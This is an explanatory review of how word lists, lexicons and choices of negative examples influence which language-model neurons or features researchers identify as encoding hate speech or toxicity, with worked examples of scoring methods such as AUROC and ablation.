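# How word lists and example choice shape findings about hate speech neurons in language models

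## What does it mean to say that a neuron encodes hate speech?

A hate speech neuron, or hate neuron for short, is a single unit inside a language model that some method has ranked highly for hate speech. It may fire on hateful text or make the model more likely to write it. A high ranking does not establish that the neuron has much to do with hate speech as people understand it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of single neurons in text models to 2015 and 2016, when researchers read through the activity of small networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length or negation. By 2019 researchers had automated the search. The practical hope is that knowing which neurons matter for a behaviour makes it possible to control it (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*). Whether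 a finding about hate neurons justifies that hope depends a good deal on what the researchers meant by "encodes" and what they counted as hate speech.

### What a neuron does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and the last one gives a probability for every possible next token. At any point on the way, the current vector for a token is the model's internal state. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward layers work on each token's vector by itself, and the neurons that matter here are the units of these feed-forward layers. (Sajjad and colleagues use the word more widely, for one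 dimension of the output of any component, so neuron counts do not always compare across papers.)

Training gives each neuron two lists of numbers, its input weights and its value vector. For each token, the model multiplies every number in the internal state by the corresponding input weight and adds up the products. A large total means that the internal state closely matches the input weights. An activation function turns the total into the neuron's activation, which measures how strongly the neuron fires. The simplest activation function keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The model then multiplies the value vector by the activation and adds the result to the internal state.

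A toy case: the internal state is (1, 2) and the input weights are (0.5, 1), so the total, and the activation, is 2.5. With a value vector of (0.2, −0.4) the neuron adds (0.5, −1), and the internal state becomes (1.5, 1). For a whole layer, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write this, leaving out some constants, as

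FFN(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the internal state, kᵢ the input weights of neuron i, f the activation function and vᵢ the value vector. In the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI that much of this research uses, the internal state has 768 numbers and each of 12 layers has 3,072 neurons, which makes 36,864 neurons in all.

The addition matters because the model predicts the next word by comparing the final internal state with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. A positive activation raises a word's probability if the neuron's value vector points the same way as the word's vector, and lowers it if the two point in opposite directions. So a neuron has an input side, the texts that make it fire, and an output side, the words it promotes.

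The text that makes a neuron fire often doesn't match the words the neuron promotes. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they took the text that made it fire most strongly and checked whether the next word in that text was the one the neuron's value vector favoured most. This was almost never the case in the lower ten layers, but the rate rose to about 3.5% in the upper layers. That is far above chance (0.0004%), and requiring the exact word is a strict test. Still, a neuron that fires on hateful text may well promote no hateful words.

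Annotators in the same study read the 25 passages that most strongly fired each of 160 sampled neurons, and found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Some of these patterns are related (one neuron fired on military topics and on passages ending in "base" or "bases"), but researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. A concept can also be spread over a group of neurons, with no single neuron carrying it alone. Sparse autoencoders are meant to address both problems. Each is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time. These directions are called features, and researchers hope each one will represent a single thing. Barez and colleagues list the ways this goes wrong: some features never fire, some duplicate each other, some split a single concept between them, and training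 from a new random starting point can produce a different set. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that the gain over plain neurons may also be modest.

### Predicting, causing and representing

Saying that a neuron encodes hate speech could mean that its activation predicts whether a text is labeled "hate speech", that the neuron causes the model to produce hateful text, or that the neuron represents the concept of hate speech rather than something that often occurs with it. Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for another.

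Prediction is the weakest standard for saying that a neuron encodes hate speech, since it requires only a statistical link between the neuron's activation and the label. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement. They also show that correlation alone cannot settle what a signal is about. Neuroscientists have long described certain cells in the visual cortex as edge detectors, but the same cells correlate equally well with boundaries between objects and with bits of texture. The same problem arises with hateful posts, which contain slurs, anger, capital letters and the names of minority groups. A neuron that responds to any one of these will predict the label to some degree. The problem also affects probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to predict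 a label. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a general problem that probing relies on information and not on use.

To show causation, researchers have to intervene in the model, usually by ablation, which means setting a neuron's output to zero or another fixed value and observing what changes. But Sajjad and colleagues caution that finding neurons by their effect on a prediction does not show what concept those neurons have learned. In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues increased the weight of ten value vectors in GPT-2 and cut the toxicity of its text by almost half. The corresponding neurons affect toxic output, but "toxicity neurons" would be an odd name for them because strengthening them makes the text less toxic. It is also unclear how much a single neuron contributes. In the 2020 study's Wikipedia model, a typical input activated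 hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top word for any single neuron in it.

Representation is the most demanding claim, and philosophers have done most of the work on it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria. The activations must bear information about the property, the model must use that information to do its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. To illustrate the third criterion, Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher who explains that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something inside the model can misrepresent a noun as a verb.

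The same criterion helps distinguish a neuron that represents hate speech from one that represents the presence of a slur. Suppose a neuron fires on a news report that quotes a slur to condemn it. If the neuron represents hate speech, it has misfired, so the model should go on to handle the report as hateful, and correcting the activation should correct the handling. If the neuron represents the presence of a slur, it has not misfired. The activation is the same in both cases, so no ranking of activations can tell them apart. Harding offers the three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and counts any pattern of activations that meets all three as a representation.

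### Hate speech and its neighbours

None of these claims is definite until someone defines hate speech. The 2019 UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech defines it as communication of any kind that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of who they are. That identity may be religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent or gender, and the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* adds disability, sexual orientation, health status and others. The definition excludes attacks on states, their symbols and officials, and on religious leaders and tenets of faith. It therefore covers contempt for a religion's followers but not for its doctrine. This distinction is hard for annotators to apply, and a neuron's activations are even less likely to follow it. The UN also notes that international human rights law has no universal definition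 of hate speech.

A tie to a group separates hate speech from other abuse, as *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues. "People from that country are born thieves" is hate speech, although it contains no swear word or threat. The neighbouring labels of profanity, toxicity and aggression each cover plenty of text that attacks nobody for belonging to a group. The definitions of profanity and toxicity below come from Perspective API, a comment-scoring service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw. The definition of aggression comes from TRAC, a data set of Facebook posts. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) collects all three definitions. The examples are invented.

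| Label | What makes a text count | An example that is not hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Swear words or other obscene language | "I burned the damn toast again." |
| Toxicity | Rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive people out of a discussion | "Nobody with a brain would post this. Go away." |
| Offensiveness | Some audience takes offence, so the answer varies with the audience | A crude joke about the dead man at his funeral |
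| Aggression | Open hostility, or a veiled attack, often behind insincere politeness | "Say that once more and you'll regret it." |

Even these definitions vary between papers. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) uses "toxic speech" as an umbrella term that includes hate speech, sexism and obscenity, while *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reserves it for vulgar or profane text, whether or not it is hateful. The latter paper also notes that very few computer science papers on the subject say which definition they use.

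Fortuna and colleagues measured how far this confusion extends to the labels in six public English data sets. They represented each message by the average of its word vectors, then averaged those over all messages with the same label in each data set. "Sexism" in Waseem and Hovy's Twitter data set was closer to "toxicity" in a collection of Wikipedia comments than to "misogyny" in another Twitter data set. "Toxicity" and "aggression", both general terms for abuse, were not close to each other. Averages of word vectors are a crude measure, and some of the distance must reflect differences between Wikipedia, Twitter and Facebook. Neither explains the conflict within the Wikipedia comments, where "identity hate" is supposed to be a kind of toxicity but 54 comments have that label without the label "toxic".

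The instructions to annotators also differ in how they treat slurs. The first of Waseem and Hovy's criteria for hate speech is the use of a sexist or racial slur. According to *Beyond Toxic* (2023), Davidson and colleagues, who built another of the six data sets, told their annotators that no word, however offensive, was enough to make a tweet hate speech. Only 5.8% of their examples were labelled hate speech, while 77.4% were labelled merely offensive. A neuron that only detected slurs could therefore look like a good hate speech neuron on the Waseem data and a poor one on the Davidson data.

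### Five choices behind a finding

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) breaks the search for a concept inside a model into three steps: supply material related to the concept, collect the activations, and compute something from them. For hate neurons, choosing the material means choosing a definition of hate speech, positive examples or words that represent it, and negative examples to compare them with. The computation requires a scoring rule, which gives each neuron a number, and a cutoff, which sets how high that number must be for the neuron to count as a hate neuron. A method that uses only a word list still has negative examples, though it may leave them implicit by treating every word off the list as one.

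A common score is the AUROC, the probability that a neuron fires more strongly on a random hateful post than on a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5. If a neuron's activations are 0.9 and 0.4 on two hateful posts and 0.5 and 0.1 on two harmless ones, the hateful post has the higher activation in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

A neuron's AUROC for hate speech can depend heavily on which harmless posts are used as negatives. For example, a neuron might fire at one fixed strength on any post with a swear word and not fire otherwise. If eight of ten hateful posts contain swearing, its AUROC against ten polite posts with no swearing is 0.9, and it looks like an excellent hate neuron. With the same hateful posts, its AUROC is 0.5 against ten harmless posts of which eight contain swearing.

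Other scoring rules can rank the same neurons differently. Sajjad and colleagues describe some methods that use a neuron's average activation on the concept and others that use the weights of a probe. A probe's ranking also depends on the penalty applied to its weights. One common penalty pushes the probe to rely on a few specialised neurons, while another spreads weight across groups of neurons that fire together. Researchers usually choose the cutoff for convenience. The top 100 neurons in GPT-2 are about 0.3% of the total, and the model has no natural boundary between the 100th and the 101st.

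To find out how much any of these choices matters, one can vary it and compare the resulting sets of neurons. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. For example, {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} share two neurons out of four, so their overlap is 0.5. Two lists of 100 neurons that have 50 in common overlap by only 0.33, because together they contain 150 different neurons. That is still far more than expected by chance, since two lists of 100 drawn at random from GPT-2's 36,864 neurons would share about a quarter of one neuron on average.

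## How does a word list decide which neurons are found?

Researchers use word lists to search for hate neurons in two ways. On the output side, they look for neurons that change how likely the model is to write the listed words. On the input side, they feed the words to the model and see which neurons activate. In both cases, the list becomes the working definition of hate speech, even if the paper's introduction defines it differently. Some researchers also use words after the search, labeling a neuron toxic because toxic words lie nearest its value vector.

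### Scoring neurons by the words they move

In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) searched GPT-2 Large for hate neurons using a set of hateful comments and a list of hate-related words. GPT-2 Large is a bigger version of the model described earlier, with 36 layers of 5,120 neurons each, or 184,320 in all.

They started from 2,000 Wikipedia comments labeled "hateful". They cite a 2017 study of personal attacks as the source of the data, and personal attacks need not have anything to do with the victim's group. They ran each comment through the model, averaged the last layer's vectors over the comment's tokens, and averaged the 2,000 results into a single "concept vector" of 1,280 numbers. They then fed this vector back in at the bottom of the model as though it were a word. This shortcut is the method's main appeal, because it lets them test each neuron once instead of once per comment.

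The word list comes in when they score the neurons. For each neuron, they compute the probability of every listed word as the next token, set the neuron to zero, and compute the probabilities again. The neuron's score is

E(n) = Σₜ | log p₋ₙ(t) − log p(t) |

where t runs over the listed words, p(t) is the probability of t with all neurons working, and p₋ₙ(t) is its probability with neuron n at zero. The ten neurons with the highest scores became the hate neurons.

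Kavuri and colleagues compute both probabilities from the internal state just after the neuron's own layer, skipping all the layers above it. So a neuron in layer 3 that matters only through its effect on layer 20 will score low. The comments also affect the score, because they determine the internal state in which the neuron is measured, but the score counts only effects on the listed words.

### What the score rewards

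Every listed word counts equally in the sum. Because the score uses logarithms, it depends on the proportional change in a word's probability, regardless of how common the word was to begin with. Halving the probability of a common swear word adds 0.69 to the score, and so does halving the probability of a slur a thousand times rarer. The mix of words on the list can therefore decide the ranking.

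Suppose zeroing neuron A shifts the log-probability of each swear word by 0.5 and of each slur by 0.1, while zeroing neuron B shifts each swear word by 0.1 and each slur by 0.5.

| Words on the list | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 swear words, 1 slur | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 swear words, 2 slurs | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 swear word, 3 slurs | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The model is the same in every row. A researcher using the first list would report A as the better hate neuron, although A mostly affects profanity. Averaging within each category before adding would remove the effect of how many words each category contains, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give swear words relative to slurs. Kavuri and colleagues don't print their list or give its length, so readers can't tell which row of the table their ten neurons resemble.

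The absolute value hides the direction of the effect. Suppose removing neuron C lowers the log-probability of each of four listed words by 0.3, and removing neuron D raises each by 0.3. Both neurons score 1.2, although C promotes the words and D suppresses them. Zeroing D to make the model less toxic would therefore make slurs more likely. The value vectors that Geva and colleagues strengthened to make GPT-2 less toxic might well belong to neurons like D.

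A neuron can also score highly without any particular connection to the list. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so when a very common token loses probability, others gain. Suppose a neuron promotes the comma, and zeroing the neuron cuts the comma's probability from 0.5 to 0.2. The total probability of the other tokens then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If their probabilities all grow by the same factor, each one's log-probability rises by 0.47. The neuron therefore scores 1.88 on any list of four words, hateful or not, which is more than either A or B.

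Kavuri and colleagues correct for this in the same paper, but only for gender. To find neurons for male stereotypes, they score each neuron on a list of male words ("he", "father", "king") and subtract its score on a list of female words. With two lists of equal length, the comma neuron would score zero, but the search for hate neurons uses only one list.

The gender results look specific. GPT-2 Large at first recognised 98.4% of men's biographies as being about men and 95.1% of women's as being about women. Turning off the top 11 male neurons lowered the figure for men to 5.0% and raised the figure for women to 99.2%. But the test compares the model's probabilities for masculine and feminine words, which is very close to how the researchers found the neurons. A test using words left out of the search list would have been stricter. In a follow-up with clusters of neurons, the researchers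 concluded that the neurons link gender with gendered pronouns and do more than store a bias, which is roughly what one would expect from a search that used gendered words.

Another problem is that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps frequent words whole but splits rarer ones into pieces. Kavuri and colleagues take their target words "from the model's vocabulary" and look up the token for each, without saying what they do about split words. If only whole-token words qualify, the list will favour common English swear words and leave out many slurs against smaller groups or from other languages. If the pieces count separately, a slur in three pieces adds three terms to the sum, and its first piece may also begin dozens of harmless words. The later pieces are even worse targets, because they become likely only after the model has written the first. A sounder version would feed in the pieces in order and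 add up their log-probabilities, so that the whole word counted once, but this would reduce the method's appeal, which is that it takes little computation.

### Ten neurons and ten sentences

To test the result, Kavuri and colleagues switched off their ten top-ranked neurons and asked the model to predict the last token of ten hateful comments. The correct token got an average probability of about 0.000005. Guessing uniformly among all tokens would have given it nearly four times that probability. Across the comments, the correct token ranked between 10,600th and 19,000th in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The researchers conclude that the ten neurons are strongly associated with the representation of hate speech.

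The damage is real, but the test can't show that it has much to do with hate. The paper gives no scores for harmless sentences, and no scores for the intact model on the hateful sentences. The ten comments also came from the same 2,000 that were used to produce the concept vector. The model predicted the correct token about equally poorly in all ten, as one would expect if these neurons were needed for predicting any text.

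The last tokens seem to have been easy to predict, too. When the researchers picked neurons only by the size of their value vectors and switched them off, the model still gave the correct token an average probability of 0.987. Perhaps the comments were repetitive, as abusive comments often are. If so, the test mostly measured whether the model could continue an obvious pattern, and the correct token was not necessarily a hateful word.

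NEAT's advantage over earlier methods is also smaller than it first appears. The strongest competitor, which picks neurons from one sentence at a time, left the correct token with an average probability of 0.100, about 19,000 times higher than NEAT did. The average log probabilities are much closer, at −10.9 for the competitor and −12.2 for NEAT. Both comparisons would fit if the competitor cut the correct token's probability to almost zero in roughly nine tests out of ten and barely changed it in the tenth. Some of its neurons had a stronger effect than NEAT's: those it found from the first comment cut the probability to about 0.0000005, both on that comment and on another one. NEAT's neurons therefore have a more consistent effect across comments, which is a point in its favour, but a general breakdown of the model would also produce a consistent effect. The paper has no section on limitations.

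### Feeding the list to the model

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used the word list on the input side. They looked for sparse autoencoder features, not neurons, related to toxicity, which they define as English profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks. They studied two layers each of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

They joined profane, vulgar and derogatory terms into one string and ran it through each layer's autoencoder. They then ranked the features in two ways, taking the five that fired most strongly and the ten that fired on the most tokens. After reading automatically generated descriptions of these features on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, they discarded any that seemed irrelevant. This left between three and eight features per layer for each ranking.

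The mix of terms matters here too, most obviously when features are ranked by number of tokens. If the string has 30 tokens of swearing and 10 of slurs, a feature that fires only on the swearing gets a count of 30, and one that fires only on the slurs gets 10. A term that the tokenizer splits into three pieces can count three times. There is also no harmless text for comparison, so a feature that fires on any bare list of words would rank high. Reading the descriptions should catch such features, but it also adds a second definition of toxicity, which is whatever the reader considers relevant.

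The test used 1,199 prompts from a collection meant to draw toxic text out of language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the continuations from 0 to 1 with Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. Setting a feature to zero lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Steering, which subtracts a multiple of the feature's direction from the model's internal state, lowered it considerably more. In GPT-2, the highest strengths brought toxicity close to zero, but nearly all of the text was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Gemma stayed about as fluent as before while its toxicity fell to about 0.11, and steering at the higher strengths outperformed all five rival methods, some of which retrain the model. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed in either model.

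These results are good, but the researchers steered with one feature at a time and reported whichever worked best on the test prompts. How they read the string also made a difference. Ranking features by number of tokens and ranking them by strength led to different best features in three of the four layers. This hardly mattered in Gemma's layer 20, but in layer 10 the best feature from the ranking by number of tokens reduced toxicity to about 0.11, compared with 0.32 for the best from the ranking by strength.

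Using a larger autoencoder for Gemma, with 65,000 features instead of 16,000, also split toxicity among several narrower features. Steering with the best one left average toxicity 0.062 higher than with the smaller autoencoder, and steering with all of them together closed most of that gap.

So features found with rude words can make a model less rude, but this is weak evidence about hate speech, as Goyal and colleagues more or less acknowledge. They say their definition misses hateful and extremist language, and they warn that a search starting from profanity may miss features for context-dependent toxicity. The earlier "born thieves" example, for instance, contains no profanity.

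### What is on real lists

Researchers who don't want to write their own list can use an existing lexicon. Three of them show how much the contents vary.

The Sentinel Project launched the Hatebase lexicon in 2013 to help detect early signs of genocide. Its page *Hatebase* describes a site where users classify terms, much as on Wikipedia, and record where they have seen them. Hatebase's *The Platform* reports coverage of more than 95 languages and 175 countries, but that coverage is very uneven. The Sentinel Project reported that over 60% of the terms were English and about 8% Spanish, mainly because its staff worked in English. It retired the service in 2022 and withdrew the interface that other programs used to query it, though Hatebase stayed online as an archive.

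The Weaponized Word project keeps a dictionary of 1,598 terms that disparage a specific group or identity, so ordinary swear words don't belong in it. In *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, Markowitz and Taylor (2025) searched for these terms in about 111 million messages from Parler, a social network with little moderation. They counted any message with at least one listed term as hate speech, which gave them 3.7 million hateful messages.

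To check their dictionary, Markowitz and Taylor had the language model GPT-4o rate 500 messages flagged for containing a listed term and 500 unflagged ones on a scale from 1 (no hate) to 6 (calls for violence against a group). The unflagged messages averaged 1.48. The flagged ones averaged 2.39, between mildly derogatory (2) and moderately hostile (3), so the average flagged message was not strongly hateful. Markowitz and Taylor take the difference as a sign that the dictionary works, and it may be good enough for comparing millions of messages. But a neuron that tracked the dictionary perfectly would still be a rather poor detector of hate speech.

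HateLexicon is much smaller and more mixed. In *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection*, Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze (2023) paid thirteen annotators in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya to supply slurs, names of target groups, and neutral words that often appear in hateful contexts. The annotators could find the terms however they liked, and those from the same country checked one another's entries.

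| Lexicon | Size | Who supplies the terms | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | Over 95 languages, with most terms in English | Users of a public website | Terms about nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and class |
| Weaponized Word | 1,598 terms | Staff, volunteers and regional partners | Terms that disparage a group |
| HateLexicon | 261 terms: 45 for Brazil, 50 for Germany, 50 for India, 116 for Kenya | Thirteen paid annotators | Slurs, group names and neutral words |

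The mix of slurs and neutral words in HateLexicon varies widely by country. In the Indian list, 35 of the 50 terms are slurs and nothing else. In the Brazilian list, 30 of the 45 are neutral words, such as the Portuguese for "hour". If someone used the whole Brazilian list to score neurons the way NEAT does, a neuron that shifted every word equally would get two thirds of its score from neutral words. Maronikolakis and colleagues label every entry by type, so users could filter these words out.

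Filtering doesn't help with words that have more than one use. In the German list, 18 terms are both neutral words and slurs, and another 5 are both group names and slurs. One of these 5 is a word that gay men use for themselves and others use as an insult. The Indian annotators listed the English word "peaceful" as a slur against Muslims. NEAT's score can't separate such uses because it depends only on the token's probability, and the token is the same whether or not the speaker means it as an insult.

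Group names are risky for a related reason. A list that contains "Muslim" or "refugee" will favor neurons that promote any mention of Muslims or refugees, including a friendly one. There is indirect evidence for this from a hate speech classifier, though it concerns words rather than neurons. An earlier study had identified, for each of the four countries, the ten words that contributed most to the classifier's predictions. When Maronikolakis and colleagues checked these words against their lexicon, they found that five of the ten Indian words and four of the ten German ones were names of target groups.

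Lexicons can also influence the choice of examples. Maronikolakis and colleagues used theirs to pick training posts for a classifier, starting with every post that contained a slur or a group name. With 96 posts per language, this worked better than random selection in both German and Hindi. The selected posts were also easier for a separate classifier to label correctly than randomly chosen ones. This is useful for training on few posts, but it suggests that word lists favour clear-cut cases, which seldom include implicit hate speech.

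### How much the choice of list can matter

Kavuri and colleagues report results for only one hate list, so it is unknown how much their ten neurons depend on it. The closest evidence comes from research on word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. For example, to test whether book reviews portray women unfavourably, a researcher might measure how close the vectors for a list of female words are to those for a list of unpleasant words.

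*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven papers drew words from the texts they were studying, seven reused lists from earlier research, six borrowed from the social sciences, and five used words chosen by hand. Some papers used more than one of these methods. The papers often gave no reason for their choice and seldom rechecked the lists they reused.

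Some of the lists included words already tied to the association being measured. One list of words for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a researcher who used it to measure whether domestic work is associated with women would partly be measuring whether "mom" is associated with women. A list of unpleasant words included "cancer", which may come up more often in texts about some groups than others. Similarly, if a list used to find hate neurons included group names, a finding that those neurons are sensitive to mentions of minorities would partly reflect the choice of words.

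Antoniak and Mimno tested whether six published lists of female words gave consistent results by measuring how close each list was to unpleasant words in two sets of book reviews. The lists agreed fairly well for reviews of romance novels but varied widely for reviews of history and biography. As a result, some lists showed no significant difference between the genres and others showed a large one, so a researcher could have reached either conclusion using a published list. Embeddings trained on a much larger collection of news articles showed the same kind of variation.

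None of this involved hate speech or transformer neurons. Antoniak and Mimno expect the problem to extend to models whose word vectors depend on context, but they did not test that. NEAT could be less sensitive, since one odd word has little influence on the sum over a long list. But it keeps only ten of 184,320 neurons, so a small change in the list could replace several of them unless those ten score far above the rest.

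Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers trace where a list came from, compare it with alternatives, and publish it in full. They consider it reasonable for a paper to omit slurs from its text if the complete list is available elsewhere. With NEAT, the comparison would take almost no extra computation. Each ablation already gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so scoring the neurons on a second list only requires adding up the probabilities of different tokens. The Jaccard overlap between the top ten neurons from each list would then show how much the choice of list affected the result.

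## How does the choice of examples decide which neurons are found?

Researchers can use labelled examples to search for hate speech neurons without a list of hateful words. They run texts that people have labelled hateful or harmless through the model and look for neurons that respond differently to the two sets. But if the sets also differ in other ways, such as length or topic, the search can pick out neurons that respond to those differences instead.

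### Scoring each neuron as a classifier

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, treated every neuron in a language model as a toxicity classifier in its own right. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments from a Jigsaw data set through the model. For each comment, they kept only the neuron's largest response to any token, measured just before the activation function. The AUROC of these maxima is the neuron's score. (They scored every output of the linear layers outside attention, which takes in more than the feed-forward neurons described earlier.)

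They then turned down every neuron that scored above 0.5, multiplying its response by

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

Suau and colleagues' method, AURA, scales down each neuron's response according to its AUROC, so nobody has to choose a cutoff or a strength. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, keeps its full response, a neuron at 0.75 keeps half, and a perfect classifier's response is reduced to zero. About half of all neurons with no link to toxicity will score slightly above 0.5 by chance, but this does little harm, because a neuron at 0.51 still keeps 98% of its response.

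Toxicity fell most in Mistral-7B, an open model, whose score on prompts designed to draw out toxic text dropped by a factor of 2.2, from 0.380 to 0.173. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 6.24 to 6.96. In the other six models, toxicity fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.1. The ranking of neurons does carry information about toxicity, because when Suau and colleagues turned down random sets of neurons in one model, its predictions got worse and its toxicity barely changed.

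Setting a fixed number of top-ranked neurons to zero reduced Mistral's toxicity more than AURA did, to 0.103, with slightly less damage to perplexity. But the right number differs from model to model, and in one model zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons made toxicity rise. Zeroing also reduced Llama 2's performance on common-sense questions, which AURA preserved.

All of these results concern toxicity. The Jigsaw label covers insults and obscenity, so a neuron that detects swearing should score well on this data. Mistral improved less on HONEST, a benchmark that measures derogatory terms in a model's output, going from 0.196 to 0.166.

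Scoring each comment by a neuron's maximum activation also affects which neurons are found. A single token can set the score, so a neuron that fires strongly on one swear word does as well as one that responds to the whole sentence. The maximum also depends on length, because a longer comment gives the neuron more chances to fire. For example, if a neuron fires on one token in twenty, at random and always at the same strength, it will fire at least once in 40% of 10-token comments and 92% of 50-token comments. If the toxic comments have 50 tokens and the harmless ones 10, this neuron gets an AUROC of 0.76, and AURA cuts its response roughly in half. If the lengths are swapped, the neuron gets 0.24 and AURA leaves it unchanged.

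Real differences in length are unlikely to be this extreme, but they do occur. Jigsaw slides hosted by Data Council list length among the imbalances in the company's own toxicity data. Researchers can deal with this by matching the two sets for length. Averaging over tokens instead would reduce the problem, but it would also dilute the effect of a single slur in a long post.

### What the harmless examples rule out

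The choice of negative examples can affect whether a neuron is found. The swear-word neuron from the first section fires on eight of ten hateful posts. Its AUROC is 0.9 when the negative examples are encyclopedia sentences without swearing, so AURA would cut the neuron to a fifth of its strength. If they are instead rude, harmless posts that swear just as often as the hateful ones, the AUROC falls to 0.5 and AURA would leave the neuron unchanged.

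For any neuron that either fires at a fixed strength or doesn't fire, the score depends only on how often it fires on each set:

AUROC = 0.5 + (p − q)/2

where p is the share of hateful texts that make it fire and q the share of harmless ones. This makes it easy to add more neurons to the example. Suppose a second neuron fires on the names of minority groups, which appear in nine of ten hateful posts. A third fires only when a text attacks a group, and it misses three hateful posts in ten. The table gives each neuron's AUROC against different negatives. One encyclopedia sentence in ten and one rude post in ten name a group. Of the friendly posts about minorities, nine in ten name a group and two in ten contain swearing.

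| Neuron fires on | Encyclopedia sentences | Rude, harmless posts | Friendly posts about minorities | Equal mix of the two kinds of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Group names | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Attacks on a group | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The neuron that comes closest to tracking hate speech ranks last when the comparison examples are encyclopedia sentences. Using rude posts instead lowers the swearing neuron's score, but the group-name neuron still ranks first. Only a mix of comparison examples puts the hate speech neuron clearly ahead, although its score is the same in all three comparisons. A researcher who saw only the first column would have no reason to suspect a problem, because all three neurons score very well there.

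Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, using the example of a search for a neuron that fires on politicians' names. If all the examples are people's names, some of them politicians', the researcher can't tell such a neuron from one that fires on anything political, such as the name of a party. If the negative examples are random words, the neuron might fire on any person's name, because few random words name people. Gurnee and colleagues advise choosing negative examples that separate the concept from everything that tends to accompany it. For hate speech, that means including both kinds of posts in the table, and probably others, such as news reports that quote slurs.

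Their own method is sparse probing, which trains a probe limited to a few neurons, or just one. They tested it on more than 100 features, such as a text's language or a person's occupation, in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They did not test hate speech, but two of their cases are relevant here.

Gurnee and colleagues used a probe to look for neurons that detect the titles of research papers, and found one that looked nearly perfect. The negative examples were random tokens from outside paper titles. When the researchers counted everything that made the neuron fire, paper titles accounted for less than half. The rest were section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they had hardly affected the score.

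Comparing hateful posts with random harmless ones could also hide the fact that a neuron fires on news reports that quote slurs. Suppose that 1% of posts on a platform are hateful, another 1% quote slurs to report or condemn them, and a neuron fires equally strongly on both kinds and on nothing else. If a researcher compares 1,000 hateful posts with 1,000 random harmless ones, about ten of the harmless posts will quote slurs. The neuron's AUROC will be 0.995, close to the perfect score of 1, even though half of the posts that make it fire across the platform are harmless.

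In the other case, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to athletes from particular sports. They then computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary and found that most of these neurons responded to anything about the sport. The hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Checks like this one, which go beyond the probing data set, are needed because good negative examples can only rule out the alternatives that someone thought of.

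### Counting how often a neuron fires

AUROC compares how strongly a neuron fires. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, looked only at how often. They wanted to find "aggression neurons" in four chat models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they counted a neuron as active on a token whenever its activation was above zero. If the neuron is active on a share pₐ of the tokens in aggressive texts and a share pₙ of the tokens in non-aggressive texts, its score is

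H = −(a log a + b log b), where a = pₐ/(pₐ + pₙ) and b = 1 − a

This quantity is the entropy of the two shares. It is zero if the neuron fires on only one set, and its maximum is 0.69, when the neuron fires equally often on both. The neurons with the lowest entropy are the most selective. Entropy doesn't show which set a neuron fires on more often, so one has to check that separately.

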